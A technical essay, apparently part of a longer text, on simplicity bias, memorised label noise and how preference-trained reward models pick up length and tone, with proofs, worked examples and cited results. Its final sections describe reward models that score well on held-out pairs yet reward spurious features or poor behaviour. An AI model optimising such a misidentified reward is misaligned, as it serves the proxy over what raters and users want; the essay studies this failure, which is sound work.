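A feature can also be easy because the rule for using it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this simplicity in artificial data by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six.

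Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling features across examples, which broke their link with the label. On data with one simple feature and several complex ones, all perfectly predictive, shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect on it. This remained true with 249 complex features and one simple feature.

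They found the same with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In one experiment, the networks relied only on the simple feature even though it was less predictive. It could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks scored about 95% on new data from the same source as the training data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help, because they all ignored the same complex features.

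Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are often the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Photographs and written answers don't come divided into simple and complex parts. An answer's length is easy to compute, but how hard it is for a network to judge the answer's accuracy depends on what the network has already learned.

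*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that a spurious feature can considerably slow the learning of the causal feature, even when the spurious feature is only slightly simpler than the causal one or about equally complex.

### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a result of this kind for a small neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch procedure.

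Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network must combine them. The third value equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh examples at every step.

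Training goes through two phases. Very early in the first phase, the weight that each hidden unit puts on the third value takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature can grow exponentially too, but the initial push on it is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 values. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the third value.

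The second phase takes up most of training. The network now classifies the examples that follow the shortcut correctly by a wide margin, so they produce very small updates. It keeps strengthening the shortcut, but more slowly, and almost stops learning XOR. For large $d$, the network ends up with nearly 100% accuracy where the shortcut holds and nearly 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, it could have learned XOR from about the same number of examples.

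The theorem assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, large batches and a wide enough hidden layer. The most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. Only the second phase depends on this assumption.

For a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. In the simulations, when there were enough exceptions, several of the ten hidden units picked up XOR after about 500 steps, and others kept the shortcut. In the simplified calculation, once the shortcut has levelled off, the XOR feature grows at the rate

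$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This value is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the causal feature grows about four times more slowly when exceptions are ten times rarer. There is not yet a full proof for this case.

### Networks that encode the causal feature anyway

A model can rely on a spurious feature and still contain the information needed to do better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset built around a correlation between bird type and background. They divided the test pictures into four groups by bird and background. A normally trained network was 68.8% accurate on its worst group. The researchers then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and refitted that layer on data with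 equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy to 91.1%. A training method designed to improve accuracy on the worst group did no better after the same refit (90%).

So the network had represented the birds well enough but weighted them badly. This is compatible with the shuffling test of Shah and colleagues, which shows only which features affect the output, since a hidden layer could represent a feature that has no effect on the output. Their theorem does go further for one small network, in which the weights on the complex feature barely moved from their starting values.

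The Waterbirds result also depends heavily on pretraining. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds. When Izmailov and colleagues skipped the Waterbirds training and fitted only the last layer, the worst-group score was still 88.2%, so most of the information about birds came from pretraining, before any exposure to the spurious correlation. On the other image datasets, however, training on the biased data improved the features. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite images.

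*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows in a theoretical model that ordinary training reliably learns useful causal features only if they are less noisy than the spurious ones. This condition matters for human feedback because a rater may misjudge a response's accuracy, while a program can count its words exactly.

*Complexity Matters* reports that networks keep spurious features in their internal representations even after they have learned the causal feature well, particularly when the spurious features are simpler.

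### Pretraining and scale

Large language models start feedback training with a great deal of knowledge, so results from small networks with random weights may overstate how strongly training favours the easier feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a reason by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the errors it leaves. With few examples, a simple shortcut gives the shortest description. Pretraining has already supplied part of the more complex rule, so the model should need fewer examples before that rule gives the shorter description.

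In this account, if the spurious feature adds predictive power, as the ink marks did, more data increases a model's reliance on the robust feature only up to a point. In one of the paper's experiments, that reliance peaked at a medium amount of data and then fell.

Pretraining doesn't remove the preference for the easier feature. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models, covering many architectures and types of pretraining, to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In the training data, 94% of the blond people were women. Before its last layer was refitted, the best model had an average accuracy above 95% but scored only 51% on its worst group. Refitting that layer did show that models with higher average accuracy tended to have better internal features.

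There is less evidence on the effect of size alone. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (October 2026) trained models on one data distribution, then a second. Small models did much worse on the second when the first had been unhelpful, while large models did almost as well either way. This suggests that larger models recover more easily from what they learn first. But the experiment varied the order of the data and did not compare an easy feature with a hard one.

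There is also reason to expect larger models to rely more on shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models with more parameters than they need may memorise the exceptions to a shortcut rather than learn the causal feature from them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the role of simplicity bias in larger-scale settings as underexplored. A direct test would be to train models of increasing size on data where two features are equally predictive, then measure which feature each model follows when the two conflict.

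## How memorising noisy labels hides reliance on a spurious feature

A model that relies on a spurious feature gets training examples wrong when the feature and the label disagree. These errors could alert a developer to the problem. But a large network can eliminate them by memorising those examples, and its training accuracy then looks the same as that of a model that learned the causal feature.

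### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, with random ones. An image network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test photographs, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test photographs.

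The researchers repeated the experiment on more than a million ImageNet photographs, with random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. The network fitted 95.20% of the labels without changing the training settings. On CIFAR-10, networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

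Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ examples that have $d$ input values each. For 1,000 examples with 10,000 values each, that is 12,000 parameters, and language models have billions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the results were a puzzle for classical theory. If networks did well on new data because they could represent only simple rules, they should have failed to fit random labels.

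### Common patterns first, exceptions later

However, networks don't learn real data by memorising each example separately. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random start and for one pass through the data. The network classified many real examples correctly almost every time or wrongly almost every time, so some were clearly easier than others. When the researchers replaced the inputs with random noise, all examples were about equally hard.

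They then gave 20% to 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Of the methods they tried, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the most effective at slowing memorisation without hurting performance on real data.

Networks learn fastest the features that many examples share, whether or not those features are spurious. They fit a mislabelled image later, because only that image trains them to make the exception. In a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water, waterbirds on land are also exceptions, so the network fits them later too.

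### When fitting noise does little harm

Researchers call it benign overfitting when memorising wrong labels barely affects a model's predictions on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens in linear regression with more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the paper studies the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

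Suppose that one strong feature, with variance 1, carries all the real information, and that there are also $p$ weak features, each with a small variance $v$ and no relation to the label. The labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, each example has a nearly unique combination of weak features, like a fingerprint. The model can use the fingerprint to fit the noise in that example's label. A new example has a different fingerprint, so the memorised noise adds only a small error to its prediction:

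$$\text{added error} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p}$$

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features, this is 1% of the noise variance. The total variance of the weak features, $pv$, must also be small compared with $n$. The fit multiplies the weight on the strong feature by about $n/(n + pv)$, so if $pv$ is large, the weak features fit the real signal as well as the noise.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error from noise is on the order of $\sigma^2(k^*/n + n/R)$. Here $k^*$ is the number of strong directions in the data and $R$ is the effective number of weak ones. Overfitting is benign only if $k^*$ is much smaller than the number of examples, $n$, and $R$ is much larger than $n$.

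These conditions are strict. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) notes that the theory is much less developed for classification. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not bring it down to zero. They call this "tempered" overfitting. They also found that networks overfitted benignly when training was stopped early.

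All of these results concern new data from the same source as the training data. Memorisation can be harmless on such data even if the model relies on a spurious feature.

### Memorising the exceptions

Take 1,000 pictures of birds. In 950 of them the background matches the type of bird, and in the other 50 it doesn't. Suppose also that the bird's shape is hard to make out in 10% of the pictures of each kind, so that a rule based on shape gets those wrong. A network large enough to memorise can reach 100% training accuracy with either rule:

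| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Pictures to memorise** | 50 | 100 |
| **Training accuracy** | 100% | 100% |
| **New pictures from the same source** | 95% | 90% |
| **New pictures with a matching background** | 100% | 90% |
| **New pictures with the other background** | 0% | 90% |

Before the network memorises anything, it follows the background rule and gets all 50 exceptions wrong, which a developer can see by checking them separately. After memorising them, it gets them all right, so training accuracy no longer reveals the problem, even on the exceptions alone. Testing the network on new exceptions does reveal it, because the network has memorised 50 particular pictures and learned nothing that helps it classify others like them. Average accuracy across all new pictures is also misleading, because it favours the background rule.

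Memorising also removes the errors that might have trained the network to use shape. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) shows this with artificial data in which a spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and is easier to learn than the causal one. Without noise to identify individual examples, the model learned the spurious feature first, and its remaining errors then made it switch to the causal one. When each example also contained noise that identified it, the model instead memorised the exceptions and never switched.

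A version of this provably holds for linear models with very weak regularisation as the amount of data grows. The spurious feature must match the label in more than 50.1% of training examples and be strong enough to be learned faster than the rest, and each example must have enough individual noise. Under these conditions, the model has perfect training accuracy, but its answers on new data follow the spurious feature almost every time.

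There is evidence of this in real networks. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the prediction for each training picture in Waterbirds depended on having that picture in the training set, and found that the dependence was greater for birds on unusual backgrounds. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is largely responsible for memorising such exceptions and has very little influence on ordinary examples.

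### Model size and the worst group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether this problem is worse in larger models. They trained models on Waterbirds and on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, and gave rare groups more weight so that all four groups in each dataset counted equally. They then measured the error in the group with the highest error.

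| | Best small model, worst-group error | Large models with no training errors, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| **Waterbirds** | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| **Simulated data** | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew, but error in the worst group rose. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature in the simulated data with noise, larger models no longer did worse.

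In the bird example, when all groups are weighted equally, the background rule gets half of the weighted examples right and the shape rule gets 90%. A small model that can't memorise therefore does better with shape. A large model can fit every example with either rule by memorising the exceptions, so the weighting no longer favours shape. In the linear case that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, a large model trained to completion ends up with the same classifier with or without the reweighting.

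Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier with one causal feature, one spurious feature, and many noise features that it can use to memorise. The theorem has several conditions:

- For every example that breaks the spurious correlation, at least 2,000 follow it, and at least 100 examples break it.
- The causal feature is noisy enough that its sign gives the right label at most 84% of the time.
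- The spurious feature is almost free of noise. With 200,000 examples that follow the correlation, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.06 around its value of $+1$ or $-1$.
- The total variance of the noise features is at most the number of examples that follow the correlation, divided by $600^2$.

With enough noise features, the error in the worst group is then very likely to be at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. Weighted training can keep this error below a quarter under similar conditions if there are no noise features and the data is unlimited.

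The proof compares the size of the weights that each strategy needs. Training favours the smallest weights that fit the data, and each memorised example adds to their size. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses the noisy causal feature has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole dataset. The sum of squared weights for the first classifier therefore grows with the number of exceptions. When exceptions are rare enough, this classifier needs smaller weights than the second, so training favours it.

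*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simple setting, no learning rule that fits the training data perfectly can meet standard requirements for ignoring a spurious feature. An algorithm that leaves some training errors can meet them.

### What later work has changed

The 2020 result depends on giving rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues themselves found that under ordinary training, without that weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training across several architectures in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. With pretraining, larger models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another. Without pretraining, size made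 little difference.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the researchers balanced the labels appropriately. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse. When the researchers showed the rarer label more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and a dataset of online comments collapsed as training went on. They attribute this to overfitting the few exceptions, which the model saw again and again. Their language models never fitted MultiNLI perfectly, and larger ones did much better on it.

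Theoretical results are also mixed. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that larger models always do better on the minority in one type of simplified network. They find the opposite for linear models when labels contain little noise. Their two groups have the same distribution of inputs but different relationships between input and label, so the proof does not directly contradict Theorem 1, which concerns a spurious feature.

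A model's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it relies on spurious features. The risk comes from memorising rare exceptions one by one, and pretraining can reduce the need to do that.

### How often raters disagree

Preference data contains many noisy labels that a reward model can memorise, because raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers was close to 80%.

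Suppose each pair has a right answer and two raters make mistakes independently, each with probability $\varepsilon$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 72.6% then implies an error rate of about 16%.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in only 58.6% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave on similar prompts. For the typical rater in the PRISM dataset, more than half of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points.

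Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75% by rewriting its instructions.

### Repeated passes over preference data

A reward model can't gain anything by recognising a comparison until its second pass through the data, because every comparison is new on the first. Memorisation does more harm when the dataset has only one judgement of each pair, as is often the case. If 70% of raters would prefer the first answer, its reward should be about 0.85 higher than the second's under the Bradley–Terry model. But the loss on a single recorded choice, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead $\Delta$ grows. Repeated training therefore pushes the lead far beyond 0.85, and in the wrong direction if the recorded rater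 was among the other 30%.

The technical report for *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, says that its reward models memorised heavily and suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass through the training data. The developers therefore limited the first stage of training, on about 4 million examples, to one pass. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), standard reward models began to overfit after one or two passes.

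*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found no significant drop in held-out accuracy, even after five passes. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it can hold steady while the gaps between scores grow far too large. That may explain part of the difference from the Command A developers' results, but probably not the collapse they saw. The two also used different datasets and models. One pass is a sensible default, but the number of passes that does harm clearly varies.

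### Random errors and errors that follow a feature

Researchers often study label noise by flipping labels at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of pairs, chosen independently. Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels weakens every feature's correlation with the label by the same factor, $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Random flips can still do harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels in that setting.

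Unlike random errors, errors that follow a feature give a model a rule it can learn. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and the accurate answer is longer in exactly half of them. Raters pick the wrong answer in 160 pairs. If the errors are random, about 80 fall in each half, and raters still prefer the longer answer in about 500 pairs. If raters make mistakes only when the inaccurate answer is longer, they prefer the longer answer in all 500 pairs where it is accurate and in 160 where it isn't, or 66% of the total. More data from the same raters would give about the same figure.

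We can't tell these cases apart by how often raters agree. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if their errors were random, and 78% of the time if their errors followed length, which is more harmful. Agreement is higher in the second case because all the mistakes are in half of the pairs.

A correction for random noise can make matters worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which assumes that each label flips with a known probability $\varepsilon$ and adjusts the loss accordingly:

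$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this turns an observed win rate $q$ into $(q - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is the true rate if the flips are random. When the errors depend on length instead, the same formula with $\varepsilon = 0.16$ raises the longer answer's win rate from 66% to about 74%.

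Disagreement between real raters is partly systematic. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagreed about an answer's length or formatting, or about whether the model should have refused. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy, although a label that looks wrong may just reflect a less common taste.

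Random labelling errors also make reliance on length harder to notice. Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in 95% of pairs. With perfect labels, a reward model that scores answers by accuracy matches all the held-out labels, and one that scores them by length matches 95%. If 16% of labels flip at random, those figures drop to 84% and about 81%. A developer who sees 81% could easily attribute the whole shortfall to disagreement among raters.

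## How reward models learn length and tone from human comparisons

When a rater picks an answer that is more accurate but also longer and friendlier, the training data includes the choice but not the reason. Training therefore leads the reward model to give some credit to every difference between the two answers. Whether it keeps rewarding length and friendliness depends on the other comparisons, how well it can recognise accuracy, and how long training lasts.

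### From one choice to a change in weights

A simple model of this process describes each answer by a list of numbers $\phi(x, y)$, such as its accuracy, length and friendliness, and scores it by a weighted sum, $\theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$. Researchers call an assistant of this kind log-linear, because the logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer is such a sum plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison depends only on the feature difference, which is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's:

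$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$$

The DPO loss on one comparison is then $-\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the change in the weights since training began. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and weights that start at zero, so one calculation covers both methods. With learning rate $\eta$, each comparison changes the weights by

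$$\eta\,\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

This is the logistic-regression update from the earlier example of length and accuracy, applied to feature differences.

### The solution for small weights

Two averages over the whole dataset determine the weights the reward model learns. The mean $\mu = E[\Delta\phi]$ measures how far chosen answers exceed rejected ones on each feature, on average. The second moment $\Sigma = E[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$ is a matrix that records how large the differences are and how differences in one feature accompany differences in another. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of $\Delta\phi$ but leaves $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ unchanged. The raters' choices therefore affect only $\mu$, while $\Sigma$ depends only on which pairs of answers they saw.

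The gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,E\big[(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

While the score differences are small, $1 - \sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for $z$ between −1 and 1. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

and the gradient is zero when

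$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use this solution to identify two ways in which a spurious feature gains weight. With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, each with unit variance, and a correlation of $\rho$ between their differences, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\left(\frac{\mu_s}{1 - \rho^2} - \frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1 - \rho^2}\right)$$

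The first term, called mean spurious bias, is positive when chosen answers are longer than rejected ones on average. The second, called correlation leakage, arises because length and accuracy vary together.

The minus sign means that leakage can make the weight on length negative. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.8 but chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones, the weight on length is −0.8 times the weight on accuracy. The chosen answers are more accurate, so we would expect them to be longer, and the fact that they aren't suggests that raters marked length down. So a reward model may still use length even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length.

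### An example with a correlation of 0.8

Now suppose that raters choose by accuracy alone. Accuracy and length differences have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the average length difference rises in proportion to the accuracy difference. If chosen answers are 0.4 units more accurate on average, they are also $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ units longer. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Length relative to accuracy |
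|---|---|---|---|
| **After one step (learning rate 0.1)** | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| **With a ridge penalty of 1** | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| **At the optimum with no penalty** | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is proportional to $\mu$, so length gets 0.8 times the weight of accuracy. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, here adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ and leaves length with a substantial weight. Without a penalty, the two terms in the formula for $\theta_s$ cancel, so length gets no weight.

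Training takes a long time to reach that optimum. The weight on length first climbs to about 0.27 around step 55, when the weight on accuracy is 0.46. It is still about 0.15 after 200 steps and 0.03 after 500. Accuracy and length mostly vary together across the pairs, so training learns to reward the two together nine times faster than it learns to tell them apart. If a developer stops training early, the model will still reward length, even though none of the raters did.

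The weight on length is zero even without the small-weight approximation. If raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model on the causal features, ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data finds the raters' own weights, which are zero for length. Those weights give the correct probability for every choice, so no other weights can have a lower average loss. They are the only weights with that loss, provided that no feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

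### What keeps the weight above zero with unlimited data

Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Moya and colleagues seems to contradict this. By this theorem, the optimum "generically" puts nonzero weight on spurious features if those features differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, or are correlated with causal features. "Generically" means for all values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ except a set so small that randomly drawn values would never land in it. The theorem assumes that score differences stay small and that $\Sigma$ is positive definite, which rules out features that are exact combinations of others.

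According to the proof, when chosen and rejected answers differ in the spurious features on average, the weight is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. With several features of each kind, that condition can be rearranged as

$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

In words, chosen answers must be longer by exactly as much as their greater accuracy predicts. The example above meets this condition, as does any case where raters judge by the causal features alone and length differences rise in proportion to differences in those features. Real values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from raters judging answers, not from a random draw, so calling them "generic" is a weak reason to expect a nonzero weight.

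The paper assumes that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change, but it also lists annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers of equal quality as a source of spurious features. Length should get no weight if the assumption holds, at least under logistic regression, and a positive weight if annotators prefer longer answers.

A nonzero weight with unlimited data therefore needs something more than a correlation between length and accuracy. Any of these would be enough:

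- **The choices favour the feature beyond what quality explains.** Raters may like long answers, or a step in preparing the data may have added a feature mostly to the chosen ones.
- **The model can't measure the causal feature well.** Length then fills some of the gap, as in the earlier simulation with a noisy measurement of quality.
- **The two features always differ together.** Training then splits the weight between them. Theorem 4.1 excludes this case, but one of the paper's small reward-learning experiments has it.
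- **Something stops the weights from reaching the optimum.** This could be early stopping, a cap on the size of the weights, or a penalty that stays fixed relative to the average loss as the data grows.
- **The model has the wrong form.** For example, if length rises with accuracy along a curve, the small-weight formula can give length some weight where exact logistic regression would give it none.

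Poor measurement probably matters most for language models, because length is easy to compute and accuracy is not. In the example, adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to the model's measurement of accuracy, with everything else unchanged, moves the optimal weights to 0.33 for accuracy and 0.37 for length. Length now has the larger weight, even though raters still ignore it. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

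Theorem 5.3 concerns the harm that such weights do later. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the preferred answers in deployment. Let $\theta_{\text{train}}$ be the weights that unlimited training data would produce, $\theta_Q$ the best weights for deployment, and $\hat\theta$ the weights from $n$ training comparisons. With high probability,

$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \text{estimation error}$$

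The estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, except for the part due to the ridge penalty. The shift term does not depend on $n$. The theorem assumes bounded features and weights, small score differences, and deployment data that does not vary much more than the training data in any direction.

The theorem takes $\theta_{\text{train}}$ as given, so it doesn't show that $\theta_{\text{train}}$ includes any spurious weight. If the weight on length is zero, a change in how length relates to quality does no harm. In the example with noisy accuracy, however, chosen answers score an average of 0.25 points higher than rejected ones in training. If the correlation with length reverses in deployment, that gap drops to about 0.015, and no amount of extra training data will restore it.

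Moya and colleagues ran one simulation of 10,000 comparisons with five causal and five spurious features, in which choices depended only on the causal features. The weights on the spurious features rose past the predicted level and then drifted down, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to score differences too large for the approximation. The slow separation of correlated features, as in the two-feature example, may also have contributed.

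### Tests on a network and a language model

Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on comparisons in which a hidden quality score determined the preferred option. Its inputs were causal and spurious features that a fixed random network had mixed together. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and this barely changed as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

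This result is good evidence that more data from the same source doesn't always help, but the settings made the result likely. Each causal feature had noise as large as the variation in quality. One spurious feature appears to have tracked quality almost perfectly, with a signal strength of 6 and noise of only 0.15. A network that ignored this feature would have predicted the training choices less well. This is therefore a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' terms, and it matches the case where the model can't measure the causal feature well.

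In a test closer to normal practice, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also gave details such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training.

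| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| **Same correlation as in training** | 92.3% |
| **Details unrelated to quality** | 74.0% |
| **Correlation reversed** | 64.2% |

The model relied on the irrelevant details, but it also learned a good deal about real quality, since it still chose correctly more often than not when the details pointed the wrong way. The labels came from a formula that ignored those details, so no rater's taste was involved. Pretraining may have contributed, because a model that has read many hotel reviews may already associate new buildings and large lobbies with good hotels. The researchers trained for one pass on a single amount of data, so this test doesn't show what more comparisons would do. (They also propose a repair, which adds equally good pairs with random labels.)

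Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ran a related test with real answers. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on choices that followed this formula. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data:

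| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| **0.3** | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| **0.6** | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| **0.9** | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs hardly changed, but it dropped by almost seven points on pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict. The correlation between them is 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so the problem is not confined to artificial data. Both qualities count toward the reward here, so the models were confusing two causal features rather than following a spurious one, but the difficulty of separating them is the same.

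Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard this as a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve, because every combination of the two qualities still occurs. In the linear model, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, so at a correlation of 0.9 a developer needs about five times as much data for the same precision. Their view agrees with the example in which length loses all its weight at the optimum, but it assumes that the model can learn to measure both qualities. These models' accuracy was below 70% on choices that follow a fixed formula, which suggests that they measured the qualities poorly.

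### Accurate reward models that prefer bad behaviour

A reward model can make such errors and still score high on held-out comparisons, even when the preferences are perfect. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

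For each task, the researchers started with a skilled policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to produce 324 runs of varying quality. They compared every pair of runs using the task's true reward and trained a small network with the Bradley–Terry loss to predict the resulting 52,326 preferences. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

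| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model's accuracy on test pairs** | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
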